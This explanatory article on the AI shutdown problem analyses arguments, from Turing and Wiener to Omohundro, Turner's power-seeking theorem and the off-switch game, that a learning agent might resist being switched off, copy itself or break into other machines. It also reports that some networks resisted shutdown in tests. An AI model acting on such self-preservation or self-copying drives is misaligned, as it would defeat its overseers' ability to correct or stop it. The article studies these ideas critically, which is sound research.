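# Whether an all-purpose learning algorithm should be restricted, and whether it could be switched off

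## The question and the argument, premise by premise

The shutdown problem in artificial intelligence (AI) is whether people could reliably stop a computer system that learns and acts on its own. The problem hardly arises with most software, because the operators know where the program runs and what it can do. It is harder for an all-purpose learning algorithm, a hypothetical single procedure that could learn almost any task from data or experience. According to one argument, such a system could take control of networked machines and copy itself, and nobody could then count on switching it off, so people should limit its freedom before they start it. Mathematicians and computer scientists have made parts of this argument since the early 1950s.

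On 19 November 2020, MrLight, a user of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, posed the problem as a personal decision in a post titled "Should I do it?" The post, which also appears under the title *Shall we bite the apple?*, describes a small program that would rewrite and improve itself until it became an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to handle roughly the same range of intellectual tasks as people. In the case, which the post presents as hypothetical, the programmer has written and tested each component separately, and each has worked as expected. The remaining steps are to translate the parts into a faster programming language, join them and start the program. But MrLight writes, "I cannot ensure that the process can be stopped". MrLight considered publishing the method, giving a funder partial control in return for a secure test site, or simply building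 the program to see what happened.

MrLight posed the question as a hypothetical, but claimed in the comments to be a few months from completing the program. MrLight also explained there the doubt about a stop button. The program would need more computing power than a laptop has, so it would run on rented machines in several parts of the world, and someone might steal it from one of them and give it a harmful goal. MrLight was 99% sure of being able to stop it in its early stages, but did not know how to tell when stopping it had become necessary, and expected companies and governments to have their own interests in the project by then.

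The thread is very weak evidence that an all-purpose learning algorithm exists, because nobody in it shows the design working. MrLight had not run the assembled program and conceded that "only a real experiment would prove it". Components that pass their own tests may still learn nothing useful when combined, and the first person to reply thought the design would most likely fail this way. Other readers also rated the question poorly, at −3 points according to GreaterWrong (2020), a site that mirrors the forum. The worry about stopping such an algorithm would still apply to any design that did work.

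### Algorithm, model, agent, shutdown

An email spam filter illustrates the main terms. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure. The filter's learning algorithm takes messages that people have marked as junk or not junk and adjusts a set of numbers, called weights, until the filter sorts most of the messages correctly. This adjustment is called training, and the trained filter is called the model. The word "lottery" might have a weight that pushes a message towards the junk folder, and a colleague's address might have one that pulls it back. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file, the software that reads it and a suitable computer can run a second copy of the filter. The models behind chatbots have billions of weights or more, so their files are much larger and fewer computers can run them, but people can copy them in the same way.

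A spam filter only sorts email. It would become an agent, a system that chooses actions towards a goal, if its maker gave it a goal such as keeping the inbox under twenty messages and let it decide how to do that. It might then unsubscribe from a newsletter, answer an invitation or delete a thread.

Shutdown means stopping every running copy of a system and keeping it stopped. Deleting a mail app from a phone doesn't shut down its mail filter if another copy runs on the mail company's servers, or if a backup later restores the app. A kill switch is a mechanism or legal power for shutting down a system on command. The phone's delete button would be a kill switch only if the phone held the only copy.

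MrLight wrote about the learning algorithm and the model it would produce as if they were the same thing, but the difference matters for shutdown. Stopping the training leaves a partly trained model that someone can still run, and deleting the model leaves the algorithm, which someone can use to train another.

### From Turing's power switch to Omohundro's chess robot

The mathematician Alan Turing mentioned the off switch on BBC radio on 15 May 1951, in one of five talks by British computing pioneers. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, reports that no sound recording of Turing's talk survives, though the BBC's transcript and his own script do. In the talk, *Can digital computers think?*, Turing (1951) said that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", they should still feel humbled.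 He was granting the switch for the sake of argument, not warning that it would fail. In another talk from about the same time, he said that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

The physicist Douglas Hartree had opened the radio series with a more reassuring account, in which a computer carries out "literally and blindly" what its programmer has thought out for it. Many people concluded that if a machine contains only what people put into it, people can step in whenever they like. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener rejected this conclusion in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). His main example was a checkers program that gave numerical weights to factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces. From time to time it paused to work out which weighting best matched the games it had won, then played on with the new numbers. After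 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer, who had written every rule but could not foresee how it would play.

Wiener then argued that stopping a machine takes information as well as the power to act. A fast machine may finish before its operators understand what it is doing, so "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared the operators to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because the brain receives no signal of where the limbs are. He also described a bottle factory that a program runs for maximum output. The owner can switch it off at any time, but goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

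Wiener's remedy was to be quite sure of the purpose before starting the machine. Five years later, the British statistician I. J. Good set a similar condition for a far more powerful device in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better ones, which could design better ones again, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Control therefore depends on the first machine already being that docile, and the passage does not mention an off switch. Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point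 outside science fiction.

None of the three explained why a machine would oppose its own shutdown, but the computer scientist Steve Omohundro did in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, in print February 2008). The paper argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies, including self-protection. He called a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however people built the system. His example was a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so an action that lets someone turn it off scores very badly by its own measure, and it will act to prevent that.

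If the robot expects to play 1,000 more games while it stays on and none afterwards, an action that lowers the chance of shutdown by one percentage point gains it ten games on average. It will take that action whenever it would lose fewer than ten games by doing so, even if nobody has programmed it to fear death. The same reasoning favours making spare copies and acquiring more computing power, and Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of the Memphis presentation, includes this prediction: "It will also try to break into other machines and copy itself." Eight years after the talk, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the case to "being turned off means that you play no chess", and said that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding it.

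The argument is simple, but it depends on conditions that people tend to omit when they repeat it. Omohundro described tendencies that appear "unless explicitly counteracted", and said that the chess robot would misbehave unless someone designed it very carefully. The robot must also pursue a goal in the outside world and be able to foresee that shutdown would end the pursuit, and a spam filter does neither. In 2008 the argument was a prediction derived from a definition, and no machine of the kind was available to test it. Later researchers have formalized it in theorems and tested it in experiments, with mixed results.

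### The argument in seven steps

The argument of the opening paragraph can now be set out in full.

1. The system could learn to control other systems on a network.
2. It would act to stay switched on.
3. It could copy itself to other machines.
4. Once it runs in many places, no single act stops it.
5. Shutdown is therefore not a dependable safeguard.
6. People should therefore limit the system's freedom before they start it.
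7. They should set the acceptable risk as they would for an act that nobody can undo.

Copying (step 3) depends on control of other systems (step 1), since a copy needs a computer to run on, and a system that spreads without permission has to gain the use of one. Acting to stay on (step 2) depends on neither, and is a tendency rather than an ability. A system might be able to control other systems and copy itself for years without ever needing to do either to achieve its goal.

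The claim about many places (step 4) can hold even if the rest of this chain fails. MrLight planned to rent computers around the world from the first day. Companies run one model on many machines to serve their customers, and a thief with a copy of the weights could run it on more. In all these cases, people do the copying. Proving that no AI system can copy itself would therefore rule out only one way of ending up with many copies.

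Step 5 can be reached by more than one route, which affects how likely the conclusion is. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the first four steps has an 80% chance of being true given that the ones before it are. The chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, so a sceptic can fairly point out that this route is more likely to fail than to hold, even though each premise is plausible. Copies that people make are another route, and so is Wiener's late discovery, which needs only one machine. The chance that shutdown is undependable for some reason must be at least as high as the chance of the likeliest single reason.

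There is also a gap between steps 4 and 5. Even if no single act would stop the system, a series of acts might. If ten data centres each run a copy, ten operators can each stop one. To show that shutdown is undependable, the argument needs a further premise that people could not find and remove the copies faster than new ones appear, or could not do so before the harm is done. Neither MrLight nor Omohundro argued for this premise, which is empirical and depends on the actual rates and times.

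The recommendation to limit the system beforehand (step 6) needs more than an unreliable switch. The possible harm has to be serious enough to justify the drawbacks of the limits, and the limits have to work where the switch would fail. This last requirement conflicts with other parts of the argument. Omohundro told the Memphis audience that a powerful system would treat any barrier around its own code as a problem to solve, and MrLight said that nobody can trap an AGI in a box. If both are right, limits fail for the same reason that the switch fails, and the sensible conclusion is not to build the system. A defender of step 6 can best reply that people can put limits in place while the system is still weak, but reach for the switch only once it has become strong enough to alarm them. MrLight's own estimate follows this pattern, with 99% confidence at the beginning and only questions about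 what comes later.

In step 7, the demand for special caution follows only if the system might be unstoppable and might also do grave damage. A program that nobody could stop would be harmless if all it did was sort mail. With most technologies, people accept some accidents because they can withdraw the product and learn from the first failure, but they can't count on that second chance if shutdown is unreliable. MrLight described the chance of disaster as "small, but not zero" and the stakes as immense, which is the usual form of the case for caution. Nobody in the thread settles how small a chance would be small enough.

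### Willing to avoid shutdown, and hard to shut down

The argument depends on two properties that are easy to confuse, though either can occur without the other. A system is "willing" to avoid shutdown if its behaviour tends to prevent shutdown, whether or not it has feelings. A system is hard to shut down if people trying to stop every copy are likely to fail or to succeed too late.

Omohundro's chess robot would resist being switched off, but if it runs on one computer with no network connection and no arms, anyone in the room can still pull the plug. Wiener's bottle factory has no tendency to protect itself, but it ruins its owner because the owner learns of the problem too late. A computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, need not represent its own shutdown, but its victims may spend a long time getting rid of it.

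*Couldn't we just turn AGI off*, a short modern statement of the argument by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, shows how easy it is to confuse being hard to stop with being unwilling to stop. Aguirre begins with AI systems that become so much a part of daily life that people can no more turn them off than they can turn off social media or the internet. The internet is a good example of something that is hard to stop even though it has no wish to continue. Aguirre then argues that a competent agent with a goal will seek power and resources, and will try to keep itself on, because these help with almost any goal. Such intermediate aims are called instrumental goals. Aguirre lists making copies of itself among the things the agent might do to that end.

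The two properties require different evidence and different remedies. If a model in a laboratory tampers with its own off switch, that is evidence that it is willing to resist shutdown, but staff might still have been able to cut the power. A slow and incomplete recall of ordinary software shows how hard shutdown can be, but isn't evidence about the goals of AI systems. Developers might reduce willingness by changing what they train a system to pursue, but that wouldn't help Wiener's factory owner, who needs to learn about the unsold bottles sooner, or an operator who has lost track of a system's copies.

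Willingness matters most when the system can also copy itself. A system with both could make itself hard to stop while its operators still believed they had only one machine to unplug.

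## What an all-purpose learning algorithm is

MrLight did not specify in the post what the program could learn. Researchers have described all-purpose learners more carefully, in three main ways. The Master Algorithm is an engineering goal that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos set out in a 2015 book. Solomonoff induction is a mathematical ideal of prediction, and AIXI extends it to an agent that also acts. No computer can run either ideal exactly, but both define "learn anything" precisely, which the Master Algorithm does not.

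### The Master Algorithm

Domingos told Worrall (2015), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Revolutionize Our Lives*, that the Master Algorithm is one "that can learn anything from data". The same algorithm would discover Newton's law of gravity from data on planetary motion and inclined planes, discover the double helix from crystallography data on DNA, and learn to diagnose and cure cancer from a vast database of patients' records.

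Domingos sorts machine learning into five schools, each with a favourite method. Slides from a talk, on an events site of the IEEE, an engineers' association, list the schools' origins and methods. The last column explains each method in plain words.

| School | Origin | Method | How it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolists | Logic, philosophy | Inverse deduction | Works out which missing rule would make the known facts follow |
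| Connectionists | Neuroscience | Backpropagation | Traces a network's error back through its weights and adjusts them |
| Evolutionaries | Evolutionary biology | Genetic programming | Varies and recombines programs, and keeps the ones that do best |
| Bayesians | Statistics | Probabilistic inference | Revises the probability of each hypothesis as evidence arrives |
| Analogizers | Psychology | Kernel machines | Judges a new case by its similarity to old ones |

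In *The Five Tribes of Machine Learning*, Domingos (2015) argued that these methods can in principle work in any domain, but that the field needs a single algorithm with the key features of all five. His own attempts include Markov logic networks, which attach weights to logical rules so that a rule can hold usually rather than always. He told Worrall that somebody might find the Master Algorithm tomorrow, or it might take hundreds of years. His definition doesn't help anyone recognize it, because it includes no test for telling a Master Algorithm from a merely versatile one and no limit on the data or computing power the learner may use.

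### Solomonoff induction

Suppose someone has seen the digits 0101010101 and wants to predict the next one. The digits fit both the rule "repeat 01 for ever" and the rule "print 01 five times, then only 1s". In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed keeping every explanation that fits and giving shorter ones more weight. Each explanation is a computer program that prints the data, and each extra bit of length halves its weight.

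If the "repeat" program is 10 bits long and its rival is 20 (the figures are invented), their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/1,048,576. With no other candidates, the probability that the next digit is 0 is 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. If a 1 appears instead, the "repeat" program is ruled out and its rival's probability rises to 100%.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, give the general formula:

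$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,x \sqsubseteq U(p)} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here $x$ is the data so far, $U$ is a universal computer (one that can run any program), $p$ is a program whose output begins with $x$, and $|p|$ is its length in bits. $M(x)$ is the probability that the computer would print something beginning with $x$ if coin tosses determined each bit of its program. To predict the next digit, one compares $M$ for the data followed by 0 with $M$ for the data followed by 1.

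In theory, the method's predictions converge on the correct ones as long as some computable process generates the data. Leike and Hutter compare it with a predictor that knows the process from the start. If the informed predictor makes $E$ errors, Solomonoff's makes at most $E$ plus a term that grows with the square root of $E$. If the informed predictor makes 10,000 errors, the additional errors are at most some multiple of 100. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes the method as a universal solution to all passive prediction problems, in which the predictor only observes.

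The sum is difficult to compute because it covers infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without printing anything more. No general procedure can tell a program that is stuck from one that is slow. As a computer ran more programs for longer, its estimate of $M(x)$ would rise towards the true value, but nobody would know how close it was.

Faster computers wouldn't remove this obstacle. Hall (2007) points out in *Self-improving AI* that the method can be proved complete only because it is incomputable. Suppose a program could learn to predict every computable sequence. Someone could then write a second program that runs the predictor and always prints the opposite of the digit it predicts. That output is also computable, yet the predictor gets every digit wrong. Any learner that can run on a computer therefore fails on some sequences, so an all-purpose learning algorithm can learn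 at most "almost any task".

### AIXI

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's predictor with a rule for choosing actions. The resulting agent, AIXI, takes turns with its environment in numbered cycles. It acts, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, such as +1 for winning a game of chess. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a decision rule that amounts to this:

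$$a_k^{*} = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} R \cdot W, \qquad R = \sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i, \qquad W = \sum_{q\ \text{fits}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

- $k$ is the current cycle, and $m$ is the last cycle of the agent's life.
- $a$ is the agent's action and $e$ is the environment's response, made up of an observation and a reward $r$, in the cycle whose number they carry.
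- $q$ is a program that might be the environment. It "fits" if a universal computer running it would answer the agent's actions with exactly these observations and rewards.
- $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$ in bits, so $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is Solomonoff's weight for simplicity, and $W$ adds up the weights of all the programs that fit.
- $R$ is the total reward from now to the end.
- Each sum over $e$ averages over what the environment might return, and each "max" assumes that the agent will choose the best action at that later point. "Arg max" picks the current action with the highest total, $a_k^{*}$.

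Suppose that one cycle is left, the agent can press a left or a right button, and only two programs fit its history. Under a 3-bit program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right gives none. Under a 5-bit program, the right button gives a reward of 5 and the left gives none. The left button scores 1 × 1/8 = 0.125 and the right scores 5 × 1/32 ≈ 0.156. AIXI gives the simpler program more weight, but it presses the right button because the reward there is large enough to make up for the lower weight.

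According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, AIXI's only assumption about its surroundings is that they follow a computable probability distribution. To be this general, AIXI relies on Solomonoff's incomputable sum, and it has further problems of its own. Hutter wrote in 2012 that a computer could at least converge on AIXI's choices by calculating for longer and longer. Leike and Hutter later proved that this fails in general, partly because two actions can have exactly equal value without any finite calculation revealing the tie. They also constructed a version that chooses an action within a small margin of the best, and a computer can converge on that version's choices.

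Limiting the agent's resources makes it computable but still not practical. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, built a version that outperforms any other agent with time limit $t$ and size limit $l$, but its computing time is of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. If $l$ is 100 bits, roughly twelve letters of plain text, $2^l$ is already about $10^{30}$. Much cruder approximations are practical to run, and by 2012 one of them had learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

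### No free lunch

Another set of results, the No Free Lunch theorems, seems to rule out all-purpose learners. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often cite these theorems to argue that no general-purpose algorithm exists and that researchers should concentrate on particular domains.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the idea with someone who gets a bowl of oatmeal every morning and predicts, from the earlier days alone, whether it will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. The rule "always guess tasty" makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Every other rule has the same record, including one that always predicts the opposite of the recent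 pattern. If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule is wrong half the time on average.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that for any two learning algorithms there are, loosely speaking, as many possible targets on which the first does better as on which the second does, counting only cases outside the training data. This holds even if one algorithm picks whichever method did best on held-back data and the other picks whichever did worst. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved an equivalent result for search. Averaged over all possible problems, a method that climbs uphill is no better at finding the highest point than one that walks downhill.

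The usual reply is that the real world isn't a uniform draw from all possible worlds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that treating every history as equally likely amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. In the breakfast example, it means the oatmeal has a 50% chance of being tasty on the third morning, even after it was tasty on the first two.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, put the reply in terms of compression. Data drawn uniformly at random can almost never be compressed much. The chance of saving 20 bits or more is at most 1 in 524,288. Real data sets, by contrast, compress easily. In one experiment, the researchers rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and fed them to neural networks designed for photographs. The tables had no spatial structure, yet the networks provably learned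 patterns that carried over to new cases. The researchers also found that language models favour simple sequences even before training.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) answers that he never claimed the world was uniform, and that its lack of uniformity doesn't by itself show which algorithm to use. His logic is correct, because an algorithm does well only if its built-in preferences suit the problems it is given, and no theorem guarantees that they will. Goldblum and colleagues add evidence that a preference for simplicity suits a wide range of the problems people actually have. The theorems therefore rule out a learner with no preferences, but they allow one that learns most things in a world as orderly as this one.

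### Learner, model and agent

These results concern learning algorithms, but people would need to switch off a running model or agent. Four examples show how much the two can differ.

A thermostat compares the room's temperature with a setting and turns the heating on or off. It learns nothing and contains no trained model, but it chooses between two actions to reach a goal, so it just about counts as an agent, in a thin sense that requires no intelligence.

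A self-taught chess program starts with the rules and plays against itself. Its learning algorithm adjusts the weights based on the results, and the finished weights are the model. The program that uses them to choose moves is an agent that deals only with the board. Its makers can stop the learning and still use the agent. Omohundro's robot could foresee being switched off, but this program can't, because the rules of chess don't mention a switch.

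A language model that only answers questions is also the product of a learning algorithm, but it is hardly an agent, because it writes its answer and stops. The line is blurred, since writing a helpful answer involves choices too. If a developer gives the same model a web browser, the goal of booking a trip, and a small program that reports the result of each step and prompts the model for the next, the combination is an agent. The weights are the same in both cases, so inspecting them alone can't settle whether a model will serve as a question-answerer or an agent.

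In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler made a related distinction between learning and competence. People call a child intelligent for learning well, and an expert intelligent for what they can already do. Drexler observes that the two go together in people, but AI developers routinely separate them. A company can train a system on the pooled experience of many machines, then release a fixed version that does its job without learning any more. AIXI learns for as long as it acts, and MrLight's self-rewriting program also lacks this separation, so stopping the learning in either would mean stopping the agent.

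### How near present systems come

Methods in the field have become more general over time. Goldblum and colleagues describe how engineers once built separate methods for images, language and tables, and now use one kind of neural network, the transformer, for all of them. In 2026 the leading systems are also trained in broadly the same way. Developers train a large network to predict huge amounts of text and other data, then reward it for succeeding at tasks. Models trained this way prove theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove, write much of the software at the companies that train them, and can control a simulated robot.

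The connectionists have come closest of Domingos's five schools to supplying a common method, which isn't quite what he expected. In ITIF's 2021 podcast *The Hype, the Hope, and the Practical Realities of Artificial Intelligence*, he predicted that the deep learning of the day would reach a ceiling "far below AGI". Large neural networks have since gone far beyond what they could do in 2021, and his forecast now looks too low, even if some new invention proves necessary. He also argued in the podcast that people would keep control of an intelligent system by setting its objective.

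Current systems still differ from the hypothetical learner in important ways. AIXI starts with almost no knowledge of the world, while a language model starts from an enormous store of human writing. People also choose the model's data, build its practice tasks and decide what counts as success. Once a model is in use, its weights usually stay fixed. It can work from notes or earlier parts of a conversation, but learning a lasting new skill often takes more training. Progress is also easiest where a computer can check the answer immediately, as with a proof or code, and slower where success is hard to measure. The training method is close to all-purpose, but the systems it produces can't learn just any task on their own.

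### From learning anything to doing anything

Even a perfect learning algorithm wouldn't have every skill it could learn. Drexler writes that a fully general one would "enable but not entail" any particular competence, because time, information and resources are always limited.

Any learner can fail for lack of data. Domingos told Worrall that curing cancer with machine learning would require both better algorithms and patients willing to share their records. In some cases no amount of related data would help, and these are the only cases where the no-free-lunch assumption describes the real world exactly. If someone chooses a password by tossing coins, for example, other people's passwords give no information about it, so even the best learner does no better than random guessing.

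Computing power sets a separate limit, as Hutter's $t \cdot 2^l$ shows, because finding a pattern in the data can require too much computation. Time matters most when the learner has to wait for real-world events. A chess program can play a great many games against itself in a day, but finding out how patients fare five years after a treatment takes five years, unless someone already has the records or a very good simulation.

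The learner also needs access, meaning some way to observe and affect the thing it is learning about. Hutter imagines AIXI in the body of a humanoid robot, and concludes that without a teacher to guide it at first, it "would simply run out of battery". (He leaves open whether such an agent could learn self-preservation or would need some of it built in.)

The first step of the shutdown argument, that the system could learn to control other systems on a network, is therefore weaker than it sounds. A general learning algorithm could plausibly produce a model with this skill. But whether a particular model has the skill depends on its training data and computing power, and whether it can use the skill depends on what it is connected to. Tests of a model are better evidence of whether it can control other systems than the fact that its learning algorithm is general.

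A defender of the argument can reply that a good enough learner would make up for what it lacks by improving itself. Hall, an American computer scientist, examined this possibility in detail. He used "universality" to mean a level of ability at which a program can keep improving itself without limit, and he distinguished this from speed. A human-level system that ran 1,000 times faster than a person could read a book in about a second, but if there were a limit to what it could learn, it would only reach that limit sooner.

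Hall found several reasons to doubt that universality is possible. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build a chimp-level AI. Self-improving programs had a poor record. AM and Eurisko, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat developed to discover new concepts and rules, began well and then stopped making progress. And any learner fast enough to be useful needs strong built-in preferences, which narrow what it can learn.

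Hall nevertheless concluded that universality is possible, and his main evidence was the scientific community. Individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions, but the community tries many different assumptions and eventually finds some that fit. Hall argued that if engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them. Science has advanced for a few centuries without reaching a visible limit, which is suggestive but doesn't prove that no limit exists. Science also advances through instruments and experiments, so it depends heavily on time and on access to them.

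Hall expected self-improvement to take off slowly, because human-level systems would first have to reach the level of research scientists and then form a community. One of his supporting reasons was a prediction that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, but programming turned out to be one of the skills that AI models acquired early. Developers can also run many copies of one model at the same time, which seems to provide a community almost at once. But the copies share the same built-in preferences, and Hall's argument relied on a community whose members differ.

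Drexler also located general ability in a group rather than an individual, but his group consists of services. A translation system might have deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology but use it only to translate. When people need something new, other services could interpret the request, design a system, test it and monitor its use. Together, the services could eventually cover almost any task, because some of them develop new services. No single agent needs to be able to do everything or to have a goal beyond its current task.

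The AI industry has followed this model only in part. Drexler thought that agents which rewrite themselves would add little value, and most commercial systems do run on fixed weights that a company updates centrally, much as he described. But companies also sell general-purpose agents, because customers want someone or something to handle a whole job. Drexler's model shows that general ability doesn't require a single powerful agent, but someone may still build one, and he acknowledged that advanced services could make dangerous agents easier to build. Relying on services alone wouldn't settle the shutdown problem either, because hospitals, banks and power companies could come to depend on them, as people depend on the internet in Aguirre's comparison.

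## Whether a learning system would act to avoid being switched off

Step 2 of the shutdown argument is that the system would act to stay switched on, as Omohundro predicted of his chess robot. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this idea. He argued that certain instrumental goals, such as staying switched on, help with many final goals in many situations, so many different agents are likely to pursue them.

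The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the thesis considers one goal at a time, but an agent can have several. Suppose a care robot has the goals of giving a patient medicine on time and respecting the patient's wishes. Staying on helps it give the medicine, but if the patient asks it to switch off, obeying respects the patient's wishes. Nobody can predict its choice without knowing how much weight each goal has. Thorstad adds that arguments about catastrophe need a stronger premise, namely that agents would resist shutdown even when carrying on would end in disaster. Such a disaster would also ruin most of the things an agent might be trying to achieve.

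### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Whether most goals favour staying on is partly a counting problem, and *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) solves a version of it. The paper uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and the best policy is the way of choosing actions that collects the most reward. The paper leaves the reward function open and examines which actions are best under most reward functions.

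In a small example, an agent ends up permanently in one of three states: switched off, in room A or in room B. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways. "Off" gets the 3 in two of them, so the agent does best to avoid shutdown in the other four. With 999 rooms and 1,000 different rewards, "off" would get the highest reward in only one of every 1,000 assignments. Turner and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. Shutdown differs from other resting places because the agent can't leave it for something better, whereas a robot that pauses in the middle of a room can still go elsewhere.

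They also gave a formal definition of power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R^{*}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the agent's current state, and $R$ is a reward function drawn at random. $V_R^{*}$ is the most reward the agent can expect from $s$ onwards, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the current state, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that is off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can stay put or move to one other lasting state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

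In the computer game Pac-Man, for example, going left when a ghost is close on that side ends the game, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible lasting outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's usual score.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its world and follows the best possible policy, and real systems do neither. "Most" means most of the ways of shuffling the rewards, with each shuffle counted equally. This resembles the assumption behind the no-free-lunch theorems, and the same objection applies, because engineers don't choose reward functions by shuffling. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, but suspect it may be hard to find one without the tendency. Their result explains why an agent could resist shutdown without any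 survival instinct, but not how likely a particular trained system is to do so.

In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar accounted for the effects of training. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, however that function scores unfamiliar situations. They then built a setting in which most of these functions would lead the agent to avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects that, on this assumption, an agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would be no more likely than not to leave an unattended albino snake alone. Modern networks do much better because they learn features, such as theft, that carry over to new cases. His objection is convincing where training has covered something similar. He accepts that models may get little practice with shutdown requests, and that more practice would make them safer.

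### Does the argument presuppose one kind of machine?

Richard Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, argues that Omohundro's prediction holds only for a design he calls Canonical Logical AI. Such a machine stores its knowledge as explicit statements, keeps its goals in a separate module, and scores every possible state of the world and tries to maximize that score. In the usual stories, it also treats its own conclusions as beyond doubt, so it carries on even when its programmers protest that it has misunderstood its goal. Loosemore finds this incoherent, because a machine intelligent enough to be unstoppable would know that its reasoning can go wrong.

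Loosemore's alternative is "swarm relaxation", in which huge numbers of simple elements keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Motivation works the same way, so no single goal can override all the others. He counted people, then about seven billion, as working general intelligences of this kind, and found no working examples of the logical kind.

One of the essay's first readers replied that knowing about a mistake is different from caring about it. If programmers write a flawed definition of benevolence and build a machine to maximize it, the machine may understand that they meant something else but still have no reason to act differently unless its design gives it one.

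Loosemore is right that the argument assumes something close to a maximizer, an assumption that is explicit in Turner's theorem. Today's large neural networks are also more like Loosemore's swarm than his logical machine. But a swarm design doesn't remove the tendency to avoid being switched off. The seven billion people in his count mostly try hard to stay alive, and some neural networks have resisted shutdown in tests. He more usefully suggests that a machine aware of its own fallibility might accept correction, and we can use game theory to work out when it would.

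### The off-switch game

A robot that is unsure what people want can have a reason to leave its off switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a robot and a person. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot moves first. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

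Suppose the robot estimates an 80% chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 20% chance that it is worth −20 (the figures are invented). Assume for now that the person always knows which value is correct.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (80%) | If the action is bad (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | +10 | 0 | 8 |

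Waiting is best because the person will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. The general formula for the advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\left[\pi(U)\,U\right]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

where $U$ is the value of the action to the person and $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows it. In the example, $\Delta$ is 8 − 4 = 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a faultless person $\Delta$ is never negative. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

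People make mistakes, however. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. The robot then gets the +10 only when the person correctly allows a good action, and suffers the −20 when the person wrongly allows a bad one:

$$0.8\times 10\times(1-e)\;-\;0.2\times 20\times e \;=\; 8-12e$$

Acting at once is still worth 4, so waiting is better only when 8 − 12$e$ is more than 4, or $e$ is below one third. If the person is wrong one time in ten, waiting is worth 6.8 and the robot leaves the switch alone. If the person is wrong half the time, waiting is worth only 2, and the robot does better by bypassing the switch.

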